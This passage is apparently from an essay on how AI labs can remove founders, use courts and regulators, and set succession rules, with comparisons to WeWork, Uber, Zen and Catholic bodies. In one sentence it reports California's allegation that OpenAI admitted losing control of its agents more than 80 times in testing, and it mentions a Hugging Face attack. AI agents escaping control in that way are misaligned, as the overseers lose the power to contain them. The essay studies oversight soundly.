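Adam Neumann co-founded WeWork, which rented office space and sublet it. In August 2019 the company published a prospectus for its planned flotation. The prospectus showed heavy losses, shares that gave Neumann extra votes, and leases on buildings he partly owned. Investors lost interest, and WeWork postponed the flotation in September. Neumann had enough votes to replace any director who opposed him, but WeWork was running out of cash. SoftBank, its largest outside investor and the most likely source of more money, wanted him gone. He resigned as chief executive on 24 September.

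| | Altman, OpenAI | Kalanick, Uber | Neumann, WeWork |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who acted | Four of six directors | Five large investors | SoftBank and other directors |
| Their leverage | The legal power to dismiss him | About 40 percent of the votes and a damaged company's need for support | Cash that WeWork could not do without |
| Public evidence | One sentence about candour | Fowler's account, press reports and Holder's recommendations | The prospectus and press reports |
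| Successor | Two interim leaders in five days | None for two months; a committee of executives ran Uber | Two executives took over the same day |
| What the founder kept | His job, and later his board seat | His shares and a board seat until the end of 2019 | Shares, and a payout package that SoftBank later cut |

The directors with the clearest legal power failed, and Neumann was forced out despite holding a majority of the votes. Large investors got what they wanted in all three cases. At Uber and WeWork, they also had far more public evidence to react to, and it was already costing them money. Three cases are too few to tell whether the evidence mattered in itself or only because it turned investors against the founders.

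This is not very encouraging for an AI lab. A lab most needs directors who protect its mission when its founder is making money by risking other people's safety, but investors may then side with the founder. The Uber and WeWork cases don't show what would happen in that situation. The WeWork case also offers little help against a founder like Mark Zuckerberg, whose company earns enough not to need a rescue.

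A founder who stays on the board can keep fighting for control. In September 2017 Kalanick appointed two new Uber directors without consulting the rest of the board, using a right he had secured the year before. Benchmark, one of the five investors, was already suing him for fraud over how he had obtained that right. The dispute ended only in early 2018, as part of a large investment by SoftBank.

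### What happens to companies that replace founders

Directors are reluctant to remove a founder because they fear destroying the company, so it matters how often replacement does harm. *Founder Replacement and Startup Performance* (Ewens and Marx, 2018) provides the best evidence for young companies backed by venture capital. It uses data on 11,929 American startups founded between 1995 and 2008, about 15 percent of which had replaced at least one founder.

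In a simple comparison, companies that replaced a founder did worse than the others. But investors often replace the founders of companies that are already failing, so this does not show that replacement hurt the companies. To estimate the effect of replacement, Ewens and Marx needed a factor that made it more or less likely but did not depend on how well a company was doing.

Ewens and Marx used changes in state law on non-compete agreements, which stop employees from leaving to work for a competitor. Fourteen states made these agreements easier or harder to enforce at different times. When a state enforces them more strictly, fewer experienced executives are free to change jobs, so startups there find it harder to hire replacements and replace fewer founders. Because a startup's struggles don't cause its state to change the law, Ewens and Marx could estimate the effect of replacement itself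 by comparing startups before and after these changes.

The result reversed, and replacing a founder made a company more likely to go public or be acquired on attractive terms. The effect was larger for founders in the most senior jobs. It also seemed larger when the founder left the company altogether, which fits Uber's experience with Kalanick.

This method works only if non-compete laws affect startups' success solely by changing how easily they replace founders. That is doubtful, since the same laws affect whether a startup can hire engineers from a competitor. If looser laws improve hiring in general, some of the apparent benefit of replacing founders may come from better engineers. Ewens and Marx also disclose that their data came from Correlation Ventures, an investment firm that Ewens advises and has invested in. Because the study credits investors with good judgement, this connection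 is a reason to want others to repeat it, though not to dismiss it.

Studies of other countries are less favourable to replacing founders. *New Firm Performance and the Replacement of Founder-CEOs* (Chen, 2021) examined 4,172 Danish startups. Those that replaced the founder were much more likely to fail, though the survivors grew considerably faster. Chen suggests that both the worst and the best companies tend to replace their founders, which would explain both results. In the United Kingdom, *Young Firm Manager Turnover and Performance* (Wang, 2019) found that losing senior managers hurt young companies. This result covers senior managers in general, so it mainly shows that experienced people are hard to replace.

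Together these studies suggest that replacing a founder is risky, but that companies often survive it and may benefit if a good successor is available. They provide little evidence about labs with thousands of employees and a famous founder, and they measure commercial success rather than safety. Ewens and Marx warn that employees loyal to a founder may leave too. That risk is unusually high in California, which has long refused to enforce most non-compete agreements, so researchers can easily follow a departing founder. The same policy makes it easier for a lab there to hire a rival's executive as its new leader.

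### A procedure for removing a founder

A board should begin by preserving records. Before the founder learns of the inquiry, an outside lawyer should copy the relevant messages, test results and board papers and tell the company not to delete anything. OpenAI's experience supports this step. Sutskever had reasons to fear a leak, but directors who exchange evidence in disappearing messages may struggle to prove later what they knew. Whether an outside lawyer should hold the copies is a matter of judgement, and this would not suit a company whose lawyers mostly work for the founder.

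Independent investigators should then examine the complaint before the board decides whether to dismiss the founder. They should interview the people named in it and ask the founder to respond to each serious allegation. At OpenAI, an investigator could have spoken to the witnesses in Sutskever's memo within a week or two and told the directors which examples the evidence supported. Uber's case supports investigating first, because its investigators had reported before Kalanick resigned, although public anger and the investors' votes also helped force him out. The board should promise in writing to publish the main findings, as Rigpa did before witnesses would talk to its investigator.

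Interviews will alert the founder, so the board may have to put the founder on paid leave during them. Leave is easier to reverse than dismissal, and it lets the board stop a dangerous release immediately without claiming to have proved anything. But it also gives a popular founder time to organize. Altman campaigned from his house to be reinstated. A sensible board would therefore cut off the founder's access to company systems and set a date for the investigators to report, perhaps four weeks away. None of the three cases shows what deadline is best.

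Before announcing anything, the directors need to know how long the company could pay its staff and its computing bills if its largest investor stopped helping. They should also try to get a written commitment that any pending share sale will go ahead whoever is chief executive. If the buyer refuses and no danger is imminent, it may be better to wait until employees have been paid for their shares. OpenAI and WeWork are both examples of how much power a funder has during a founder's removal.

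It is harder to say when to tell the funder. OpenAI's board told Microsoft about Sam Altman's removal so late that the company was bound to be angry. But Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, was soon working closely with Altman on his return, and telling Microsoft two days earlier might have ended the plan to remove him. A few hours' notice is probably a reasonable compromise, with a director ready to answer questions. The directors should use the same hours to speak to the ten or twenty researchers whose departure would do the most damage, and offer them a reason to stay for six months.

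Before a board removes a founder, the interim leader must agree to defend the decision in public. OpenAI's directors chose Mira Murati, who shared many of their complaints, and they seem to have assumed she would support the dismissal. They should have asked her what she would tell her staff on Friday afternoon, and found another candidate or taken more time if she could not answer. WeWork had two executives ready to take over, while Uber managed for two months with a committee, so having a permanent successor seems less important than having an interim leader who won't change sides.

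The board's announcement should include at least one specific reason that employees can judge for themselves. If the founder told directors on 3 March that the safety panel had approved a model, and the panel's records show that it never met, the board could explain this in two sentences without naming the person who noticed. A lawyer should check the wording, because a false accusation could ruin someone and expose the company to a lawsuit. The announcement should also include the founder's reply. OpenAI's silence is good evidence that boards should publish their reasons, though Murati's conduct shows that some people will hear the reasons and still want the founder back.

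Finally, the directors should agree in advance on what would justify reinstatement. They might agree to take the founder back if investigators find that he believed what he told them, but not if he knowingly misreported a safety result, however many employees sign a letter supporting him. This recommendation is a judgement, since none of the three boards is known to have tried it. Agreeing in advance would force the directors to discuss whether they would accept losing most of the staff, or even the company, to keep the founder out. Toner thought OpenAI's collapse could be consistent with its mission, while Sutskever was sure it would not be. They seem to have discovered that they disagreed only after both had signed the dismissal.

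## Using courts and regulators when internal checks fail

When directors can't or won't restrain a founder, someone outside the company may still be able to sue. But only people with standing, the legal right to bring a case, can do so, and most of the people a dangerous model might hurt don't have it.

| Who can act | What they must prove | What they can obtain |
|---|---|---|
| State attorneys general, over a charity's assets | The directors diverted the assets from the charity's purpose or neglected their duties to it | Court orders to block a deal, recover assets or remove directors |
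| Shareholders of a public benefit corporation | The directors' decision was uninformed, self-interested or beyond what any sensible person would approve | Usually an order to the company, rarely money from the directors |
| The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) | Someone misled investors about something important, in fraud cases usually knowingly or recklessly | Fines, repayment of profits, a ban on running a listed company |
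| California's attorney general, under SB 53 | The lab broke the act's reporting rules or its own published safety framework | Up to $1 million per violation |
| California's attorney general, under general business and nuisance law | The lab used unlawful, unfair or deceptive practices, or seriously endangered the public | Orders to change practices, penalties, repayment |

### Shareholders, securities regulators and state AI law

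Only shareholders can sue the directors of a public benefit corporation for failing to balance profit against its purpose. Under the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations*, those who sue must together own at least 2 percent of the shares or, in a listed company, shares worth $2 million, whichever is less. At Anthropic's closing price on 20 November 2026, about 22,500 shares would have met the $2 million threshold. OpenAI was still private in May, when it was valued at $852 billion, so shareholders would have needed a combined stake of about $17 billion to sue. Few investors with stakes that large would sue to make a company earn less. Anthropic's trustees probably couldn't sue, because their trust holds only one share.

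Shareholders who do sue will find it hard to win. A court will accept a decision if the directors were informed and disinterested, unless "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve" it. Suppose a lab's directors read the safety team's objections and the sales forecast, discuss them for an hour and release the model. They would almost certainly win in court, whatever harm the model later caused. Directors owe no duty to the people the company's public purpose is meant to benefit, and owning shares does not by itself give them a conflict of interest. The company must report on its purpose at least every two years, but the board chooses the measures, and the company has to send the report only to shareholders.

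The SEC can act faster when a founder misleads investors. In August 2018 Elon Musk tweeted that he had secured funding to take Tesla private. By the end of September the SEC had sued him and he had settled without admitting wrongdoing. He gave up Tesla's chairmanship for three years but stayed on as chief executive, and he and the company each paid $20 million. Investors can also sue. According to Mealey's *Elon Musk Appeals Order Mostly Upholding Verdict In Stock-Price Manipulation Case* (2026), a jury found against Musk in a case over his conduct before he bought Twitter, a judge mostly upheld the verdict, and Musk appealed in August 2026.

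A company can comply with disclosure law by admitting how dangerous its work is. Anthropic warned in its amended prospectus that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover the harm from a catastrophic AI incident. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* cites this warning as evidence against the company. But the warning probably protects Anthropic against legal claims from its investors, and it doesn't protect anyone else.

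The fund and three other nonprofits brought that case in November 2026 against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI companies. Private plaintiffs under California's Unfair Competition Law, unlike the state's attorney general, must show that the practice cost them money or property. That may be difficult for groups worried mainly about future disasters.

California's SB 53 lets the attorney general penalize a large lab for breaking its own safety framework, which gives outsiders some power over promises that were once voluntary. But the lab writes the framework and can weaken it, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons. Labs may also challenge state rules in court. xAI asked a judge to suspend a different California law, which requires companies to disclose what data they train models on. The judge refused, and Law360's *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps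 Consumers* describes the state's defence of that decision on appeal.

### How two attorneys general changed OpenAI's restructuring

State attorneys general have more authority over OpenAI than over other labs because it began as a charity. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, supervises charitable assets in the state, including those of nonprofits incorporated elsewhere. In Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, the attorney general represents a charity's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity".

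In 2024 OpenAI planned a restructuring that would have ended the nonprofit's oversight of the business. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, opened a review that October, and California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, investigated too. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), OpenAI agreed to keep the nonprofit in control after "engagement and prompting" by both attorneys general. The department is describing its own success, but OpenAI also said at the time that it changed its plan after talking to both offices and to civic leaders. Jennings hired outside lawyers and an investment bank, Moelis, to check whether the new terms were fair to the nonprofit. In October 2025 she and Bonta announced that they would not object.

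Either of them could have sued to block the deal, and OpenAI had more to lose from a delay than they did. The Stanford law professor Robert Bartlett explained in CalMatters' *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025) that nonprofit status made it hard for OpenAI to raise capital and pay employees in shares. The restructuring would also make it easier for OpenAI to go public. A lawsuit might have delayed the restructuring for years, even if OpenAI had eventually won.

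The attorneys general used this leverage to preserve the nonprofit's right to choose the company's directors and the safety committee's power to halt releases. The California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) also requires OpenAI to give the state 21 days' notice before the nonprofit consents to a change in the company's mission, a change of control or the loss of its right to appoint directors. Senior executives must be available to meet Bonta's office every quarter. A San Francisco court will settle disputes, and OpenAI cannot end the agreement without the state's consent.

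Much of this gives the state information rather than a veto. If OpenAI's nonprofit decided to give up control, Bonta would have three weeks to examine the plan and might have to persuade a judge to stop it if he objected. The agreement also requires annual training to remind directors who sit on both boards that their duty is to the mission, and the company's own chief compliance officer will be one of the trainers.

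Eyes on OpenAI, a coalition of more than 60 California nonprofits, had argued that OpenAI should transfer its assets to an independent charity. The coalition's model was Blue Cross of California, a nonprofit health insurer that moved assets into a for-profit subsidiary in the 1990s and later gave more than $3 billion in stock to two foundations. In its *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), OpenAI told California Attorney General Rob Bonta that a petition from nonprofits and labour leaders rested on "serious misconceptions" about its charitable focus. The coalition's complaint about overlapping boards still looks justified, since most directors sit on both the nonprofit and for-profit boards.

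Both states took further action after the attack on Hugging Face. Delaware served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena, as Baker (2026) reports in *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack*. California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 under business and nuisance law rather than its powers over charities. In the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, Bonta alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards. He also says the company admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing and answered his subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted messages.

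No court has ruled on these allegations. In *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026), OpenAI's spokesperson said the state was singling the company out over a problem every major lab has identified. He said OpenAI had published detailed technical and independent reports and would keep working with Bonta's office. But if the complaint is accurate, a year of scheduled meetings did not give the state a reliable way to learn what was happening inside the lab.

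### Why Musk v. OpenAI failed

Musk gave OpenAI about $38 million in its early years and sued it in 2024. He claimed that Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had breached a charitable trust by turning the nonprofit towards profit, and had unjustly enriched themselves. He wanted the court to remove Altman from the board, undo the for-profit structure and send the damages, reported as $134 billion or $150 billion, to OpenAI's charitable arm.

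After a three-week trial in Oakland in May 2026, nine jurors took two hours to find that Musk had sued OpenAI too late, according to Associated Press' *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). He had three years to sue, and he knew or should have known about OpenAI's move towards profit long before 2024. The jury was only advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted its finding and dismissed the case.

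The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss, calls verdict a "calendar technicality"* (2026) reports that the jurors answered only the questions about timing. They did not decide whether Musk's donations had created a charitable trust or whether Altman and Brockman had breached it. Altman's candour with his directors came up in testimony, but Musk had not asked the court to rule on it separately. The verdict therefore did not settle whether Altman had misled the old board.

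Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California. Gonzalez Rogers suggested that he would struggle, because the timing was a question of fact and there was "a substantial amount of evidence" for the jury's answer (Goldman, 2026, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*). The Ninth Circuit does not appear to have ruled by early December 2026.

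Time limits on lawsuits are a particular problem for people who trust a founder. A donor who asks about a worrying rumour and accepts a reassuring explanation may lose the right to sue while waiting to see whether it is true. Musk is a poor example, since OpenAI's lawyers argued that he had himself proposed a for-profit structure under his control.

The trial still gave other investigators material they could use. *OpenAI Report Card* notes that court filings put Altman's stakes in about nine companies that deal with OpenAI at more than $2 billion. Ten state attorneys general have asked the SEC to examine his business dealings before OpenAI sells shares to the public. A congressional committee is also investigating, though none of this shows that he broke the law.

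### A regulator that punished trustees

The UK's charity regulator acted against trustees of the Rigpa Fellowship, the British arm of Sogyal Rinpoche's organization, for how they handled complaints about him. The Charity Commission's *Charity Inquiry* (2020) found that two trustees had known of abuse allegations and failed to act. Patrick Gaffney told officials he had seen about half a dozen physical acts by Sogyal but would not call them violent. Susan Burrows said nobody had told her of any abuse before 2017, though she had signed a 1994 circular about a lawsuit alleging abuse.

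The commission disqualified Gaffney from serving as a trustee of any charity for eight years. It removed Burrows and banned her permanently. It also treated the former trustees' failure to report earlier allegations as misconduct or mismanagement. Trustees therefore faced personal consequences for ignoring warnings, even though they had not abused anyone. By the time the inquiry closed, the charity had new trustees and safeguarding rules and had cut its governance ties with Rigpa abroad.

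The commission acted very late. It had discussed allegations of serious sexual abuse with all four trustees in November 1994. It has since destroyed its internal records, but it appears to have accepted assurances from most of the trustees and done nothing more. It opened a case in August 2017, a month after eight former students made their accusations, and began a formal inquiry in November 2018. It reported in November 2020, more than a year after Sogyal died.

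The ban also had little force abroad. Rigpa UK (2020) said in June that some overseas Rigpa centres had invited Gaffney to teach online. An AI lab's staff, computers and customers may also be spread across many countries, so one regulator's order may leave much of the business unaffected.

### Andrew Hall's argument for outside enforcement

Andrew Hall, a political economist who has helped Meta design outside oversight of its content decisions, argues that a company's own rules are a constitution only if someone outside the company can enforce them. In *The Enlightened Absolutists* (2026), he praises the thought behind Anthropic's constitution for its model Claude, but objects that the company writes, interprets and enforces the document and can change it at will. He compares Anthropic to Frederick the Great, the Prussian king who believed in religious tolerance and a free press but left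 no institutions to make his successors respect them.

Hall thinks constraints work when powerful people have reasons to obey them. After England's revolution of 1688, the Crown needed Parliament's consent to raise taxes, and Parliament could credibly threaten to remove a monarch. In return Parliament funded the state, so both sides gained from keeping the bargain. Hall says a lab's enforcer could be a government, an independent trust or an insurer with the right to inspect records, as long as the lab can't dismiss the enforcer or rewrite the contract alone.

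One proposal would start with an outside board of five to seven people whose job is to prevent anyone, including the company and its AI, from gaining dictatorial power. The board would have a contractual right to see safety evaluations and internal deliberations. It could delay a release by 90 days for an independent review, either by its own vote or after a petition from employees. A lab worried about falling behind could promise to accept such a board once its rivals did.

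By Hall's standard, OpenAI's agreement with California is closer to a constitution than Claude's constitution is, because OpenAI cannot end the agreement alone and a court can enforce it. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust falls in between, because the founders and employees may be able to overrule it together.

### Objections to outside enforcers

Hall concedes that no outside body yet has the technical competence to evaluate the most advanced models, and that AI may develop faster than any structure meant to govern it. California's dealings with OpenAI support him. California sued OpenAI four months after the attack on Hugging Face, and a trial could take years, while labs release new models every few months. Under one clause, the state can charge OpenAI for experts to review a change of control, but not a safety test.

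Delay can also hurt a lab. While OpenAI wanted the attorneys general not to oppose its restructuring, each month of review put more pressure on the company. Now that California has to prove wrongdoing after the event, delay mostly helps OpenAI. This is a reason to give outsiders a say before a model is released, instead of only a right to sue afterwards. But a confused official could then hold up a harmless or useful model.

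Companies can also win regulators over. *Bonta approves OpenAI restructuring, saying he got concessions* (Daily Journal, 2025) describes a heavy lobbying campaign before Bonta approved the restructuring. His agreement with OpenAI repeatedly mentions jobs and economic growth in California, and commits the company to keeping its headquarters there. A state that fears losing an employer may accept weaker terms, although Bonta's lawsuit a year later suggests that OpenAI had not captured his office. Governments may also want something a lab ought to refuse, as in Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon.

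Rivals can use the courts too. OpenAI's lead lawyer called Musk's case a "hypocritical attempt to sabotage a competitor" (The American Bazaar). A judge dismissed xAI's separate claim that OpenAI had stolen trade secrets (Reuters, *US judge dismisses Musk's xAI trade secret lawsuit against OpenAI*, 2026). In a third case, due before a Texas jury in March 2027, Musk's companies accuse Apple and OpenAI of conspiring to monopolize the chatbot market.

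Evidence from a rival can be true whatever the rival's motives, and the Oakland trial put far more about Altman's conduct on the public record than OpenAI's own investigation did. But a rival can drop a case whenever that suits its business. Musk's companies settled with Apple in September 2026, and neither side disclosed the terms, according to the Chinese report *OpenAI与马斯克年内第二次庭审交锋* (华尔街见闻, 2026).

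## Setting succession rules and term limits

Directors can avoid some of the turmoil of removing a founder by deciding in advance how long a leader serves and who comes next. A fixed term gives them a date on which they must decide whether the founder should stay, so nobody has to accuse the founder of anything to raise the subject. Religious and mutual-aid organizations have used such rules for decades, with mixed results.

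### Weber's ways of choosing a successor

Max Weber described six ways of replacing a charismatic leader. Although he wanted to explain how authority survives rather than how to restrain it, each method also affects who can question the new leader.

| Method | Example | Effect on accountability |
|---|---|---|
| Search for someone with the right qualities | Tibetan monks looking for a new Dalai Lama | Followers can check a candidate against agreed signs, but whoever interprets the signs controls the result |
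| Oracle or drawing of lots | Priests consulting a god | Nobody has to justify the choice |
| Designation by the leader | A prophet naming a disciple | The successor owes the post to the predecessor and has a reason to protect him |
| Designation by the leader's staff | Cardinals choosing a pope | The staff know the candidates, but may prefer one who will protect their own positions |
| Heredity | A monarchy | Nobody judges the successor's ability |
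| Charisma of office, passed on by ritual | The ordination of a priest | People obey whoever holds the post, so they can accept a replacement |

An AI lab can most easily slip into letting its founder designate a successor, since the founder knows the candidates best and the directors trust the founder's judgement. Even heredity is more likely than it sounds. Facebook warned in its 2012 prospectus that if Mark Zuckerberg still controlled the company when he died, control might pass to a successor he had designated.

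Charisma of office helps accountability most, but it can also protect a bad leader. In an encyclopedia entry on charisma, the sociologist William Swatos notes that a sacred office can sanctify its holder's actions regardless of the holder's moral character. Weber, in *Economy and Society*, also expected conflict between charisma of office and personal charisma. For example, a lab's new chief executive might have the title while a co-founder still has the staff's trust.

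### Alcoholics Anonymous and the National Council on Alcoholism

Researchers have studied charismatic leaders far more than what happens after they leave. The dissertation *How is charisma routinized?* quotes the leadership theorists Jay Conger and Rabindra Kanungo, who wrote in 1998 that "we know almost nothing" about the subject. The main earlier study is Harrison Trice and Janice Beyer's *Charisma and Its Routinization in Two Social Movement Organizations* (1986).

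Trice and Beyer compared two American organizations with related causes. Bill Wilson and Robert Smith founded Alcoholics Anonymous (AA) in 1935 to help drinkers stop. Marty Mann, who had stopped drinking with AA's help, founded what became the National Council on Alcoholism in 1944 to change how the public saw alcoholism. The two organizations shared a period and a set of ideas, so neither the period nor those ideas are likely to explain why the organizations developed differently.

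Trice and Beyer looked for five elements of routinization:

- an administration that can carry out the founder's programme without the founder;
- rites that pass some of the founder's charisma to other people;
- written and spoken traditions that preserve the founder's message;
- a successor who resembles the founder;
- continuing commitment to the original mission.

They judged that AA had routinized its founder's charisma much more successfully than the council had. This may be because AA members tell their own stories of recovery at meetings and sponsor newcomers, so thousands of people keep repeating what Wilson first did with Smith. The council relied heavily on Mann's lectures and her gift for publicity, which others could not easily reproduce. AA members also had a personal reason to stay, since many believed it kept them sober. With only two cases, it is impossible to tell how much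 of AA's success came from this advantage and how much from good organizational design.

AA limits personal authority by keeping terms of office short. Local groups usually change their officers every few months or every year or two. Each area's delegate to the annual conference serves two years and normally does not serve again. AA's principles, the Twelve Traditions, describe leaders as "trusted servants" who do not govern. They also call for members' anonymity in the press, which makes it hard to become a celebrity through AA. Wilson did much of the work on the Traditions in the 1940s, according to the World Religions and Spirituality Project's *Alcoholics Anonymous*. In 1955, more than fifteen years before he died, he formally handed responsibility for AA to its conference. This gave members time to learn that AA could run without him while he was still around to help.

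By 2007 AA had nearly 2 million members and more than 106,000 groups, according to *Twelve Defining Moments in AA History* (2008). This is good evidence that an organization can outlive a charismatic founder, but weaker evidence that it can deal with misconduct. Hoffmann found in *Communal Individualism* that AA members have no formal authority to settle their conflicts and often manage them through avoidance and tolerance. That may be enough for minor quarrels, but it offers little protection to a newcomer harassed by a respected older member, because nobody above the group can discipline that member.

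A lab cannot copy most of this, since someone has to decide whether to release a model and answer for the decision. But a founder could follow Wilson's example by handing over control while still healthy and well regarded.

### The San Francisco Zen Center after Richard Baker

Shunryu Suzuki, the Japanese priest who founded the San Francisco Zen Center, chose Richard Baker as his successor and only American heir. Baker became abbot in 1971, the year Suzuki died. He used a hand-picked council of senior priests to get around the center's legal board, according to a New York Review of Books review of a history by Michael Downing, who interviewed more than eighty people. In 1979 he persuaded the council to give him $25,000 for a BMW. He also had affairs with students and lied about them. In March 1983 he stopped hiding an affair with the wife of a close friend, who was a major donor, and years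 of complaints came out.

The center's board handled the crisis more openly than OpenAI's directors did forty years later. It first decided to tell every student individually, so that they all had the same facts, according to the newsletters collected in *Richard Baker in the SFZC Wind Bells*. Baker went on leave in April and resigned in December. The board gave him a year's financial support and invited Dainin Katagiri, a priest who had worked with Suzuki, to serve as abbot for a year. The board's openness may not have decided the outcome, though. According to The New York Review of Books, Baker's followers were already so demoralized that nobody defended him.

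The center kept lifetime leadership at first. Baker's heir, Reb Anderson, became abbot for life about three years later. After a year, the board cut back his powers after a scandal over a gun he had taken from a dead body and later carried while looking for a man who had robbed him. According to The Pluralism Project's *Changing Patterns of Authority*, the center then decided to elect two abbots to four-year terms.

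San Francisco Zen Center's *Governance* (2023) sets out a later version of the rules. The Elders Council, made up of senior practitioners, proposes each abbot, and two-thirds of the board must approve. Abbots serve four years, and their terms can be extended twice, by three years each time. Removing an abbot requires a two-thirds vote of both bodies and 30 days' written notice, and the abbot can speak but not vote. A president who answers to the board runs the business side, and the board has its own chair. In Lion's Roar's *Forum*, Steve Stücky, then an abbot, said that the elders choose candidates because a board alone would not reflect the confidence of the whole community.

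Stücky's illness later forced an unplanned succession. In an announcement, the San Francisco Zen Center described a transition group that included an abbess, an abbot-elect, the board's chair and the president. Two experienced teachers took on new roles, and the elders noted that the abbots' terms should not all end together. Because several people had shared leadership, the center had others who could step in.

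Other safeguards did not last. The center once nominated two candidates for every open board seat but stopped because the losers felt hurt and became less willing to help, according to *A Message to Members about Changes to Board Elections and SFZC's Bylaws* (Cutts, O'Connell and Bye, 2016). After that, members could only approve or reject a single candidate, and they always approved. In 2016 the board decided to choose its own members. It also replaced an ethics council that "never functioned successfully" with a new procedure for resolving conflicts.

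Abbots could also lead for twenty years by changing posts, because the ten-year maximum applies to each post separately. San Francisco Zen Center's *Update on SFZC Abbatial Structure* (2026) reports that the board extended the terms of all three abbots in April 2026 and formally gave one of them, David Zimmerman, two posts at once. The elders agreed to the arrangement, which had already been operating informally, and the center announced it publicly. None of this suggests wrongdoing, but it shows how organizations relax term limits when leaders are trusted and convenient to keep.

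### The Vatican's term limits

In June 2021 the Vatican imposed term limits on the leaders of more than a hundred international Catholic associations and similar bodies, most of them lay movements. The Holy See Press Office's *Decree of the Dicastery for the Laity, the Family and Life* (2021) limits terms on an association's central governing body to five years, and nobody can stay on that body for more than ten years in a row. The head can hold that job for at most ten years in a lifetime. Earlier years in other posts don't count toward the head's limit, so one person could still spend twenty years in the leadership.

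A former head must also wait two terms before taking another post on the governing body, which makes it harder for them to keep running the association through a loyal successor. Full members must have at least an indirect say in electing the leadership. Associations whose leaders had already passed the limits had two years to hold elections.

The Holy See Press Office's *Explanatory Note* (2021) gives two main reasons for term limits. Leaders without them find it easier to treat the movement's founding inspiration as their own and to centralize power, which can lead to "real abuses". Rotation also brings in a new generation and encourages associations to train people for leadership.

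The Vatican can exempt founders if it thinks this would help the association's development and stability, and if the central governing body clearly wants it. The second condition is a poor safeguard, because a revered founder's admirers are likely to sit on that body. The decree also does not cover posts governed by the rules for religious orders, so it would not have limited Marcial Maciel at the Legion of Christ.

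At least one prominent leader left soon after the decree took effect. Julián Carrón had led the movement Communion and Liberation since its founder died in 2005 and won another six-year term in March 2020, according to Angelus News. He resigned in November 2021, nearly two years before the deadline for elections. He said in his letter that he wanted to help the change of leadership take place freely (Communion and Liberation, *Fr. Julián Carrón has resigned as President of the Fraternity of CL*, 2021). The decree may not have been his only reason, since Pope Francis had also put a delegate in charge of the movement's consecrated members (*Pope Francis Appoints Delegate to Oversee Communion and Liberation’s Consecrated Laity*).

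The change did not end the struggle over who should lead the movement. InfoVaticana's *The Vatican approves new Statutes for Communion and Liberation* (2025) reports that a priest whom the Holy See had blocked from succeeding Carrón had denounced the current leaders to church officials in Milan. This is an allegation from a partisan outlet. If it is accurate, the Vatican could end a leader's term more easily than it could transfer his followers' loyalty to a successor.

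The limits have also had less effect elsewhere than observers expected. Instituto Humanitas Unisinos (2021) listed Marco Impagliazzo, president of the Community of Sant'Egidio, among the leaders likely to leave, but the community re-elected him for five more years in January 2025. It is unclear how his re-election fits the ten-year limit, and he is not the founder. The Focolare movement's president welcomed the decree and told New City Philippines that her movement had been introducing rotation for years, so the decree probably matters least in movements like hers.

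Nobody seems to have compared complaints of abuse before and after 2021, so it is not known whether the limits have prevented any.

### How routinization can fail

Even an organization with offices, committees and an orderly succession can exist partly to protect its founder. The Legion of Christ had a new head when the Vatican disciplined its founder, Maciel, in 2006, but it went on defending him for almost four years. Successors often have a motive to do this because their own authority comes from the founder. At a lab, the founder's chosen chief executive might be slow to admit that an old safety claim was false, especially if the admission would hurt the share price.

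Administrators can also use a founder's authority without being accountable for it. After the Indian guru Bhagwan Shree Rajneesh stopped speaking in public in the early 1980s, his secretary, Ma Anand Sheela, ran his commune in Oregon in his name. In 1984 some commune members contaminated restaurant salad bars with salmonella as part of a plan to win a local election, and 751 people fell ill. Sheela went to prison for her part in this and other crimes, and Rajneesh said he had not known about them. In a lab, a deputy who says that the founder wants a test skipped may be telling the truth, exaggerating or guessing. Staff can't tell which unless the founder has to sign such decisions.

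An organization can also lose its purpose in a smooth succession. Directors looking for someone to manage thousands of people and reassure investors may choose an executive who regards safety commitments as a formality. *Becoming Bureaucratic* (Awbrey, 2008) found that Alcoholics Anonymous had become a rational, bureaucratic organization like those around it, though it still exists to help people stop drinking. A lab may be more likely to abandon its mission, because doing so could be profitable. If the founder explains the mission mainly in talks to staff, a successor can also reinterpret it easily. If the lab recorded why it adopted each commitment, a successor would at least have to argue with those reasons.

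### What a lab should decide in advance

A lab first needs an emergency successor, someone who could run it tomorrow if the chief executive died, fell ill or had to go on leave. The board should choose this person, put the choice in writing and review it every year. The person must know about the choice and agree to it, because an unprepared interim leader can quickly change sides, as happened at OpenAI in 2023. The plan should also specify who makes safety decisions in the meantime, especially at a lab like OpenAI, where the chief executive normally has the final say on risky models. The safest rule is to release no such model until the board has named someone else to make that decision.

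Choosing a planned successor is separate from choosing an interim one, because the person who can keep a lab steady for three months may be wrong for the next five years. The founder can suggest names, but the board should get to know several candidates without the founder present. The directors who protect the mission should interview each candidate about a past decision in which safety cost money. Suzuki's choice of Baker is a warning against leaving the decision to the founder. The New York Review of Books suggests that Baker probably looked like the priest best able to hold a growing organization together. He did that well, but nobody other than Suzuki had the authority to ask about his possible weaknesses.

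Companies seldom name a future chief executive publicly, because the favourite becomes a target and the other candidates may leave. The New York Stock Exchange requires most of its listed companies to adopt guidelines on succession, including emergencies, but Nasdaq, where Meta and Alphabet list their shares, has no equivalent rule. Outsiders therefore have only scraps of information about the labs:

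- Anthropic's founders can name successors to their shared voting power, but this does not determine who would replace Dario Amodei as chief executive.
- Sam Altman told the economist Tyler Cowen in 2025 that he would be ashamed if OpenAI were not the first big company with an AI chief executive. He did not explain how a board would hold such a successor to account.
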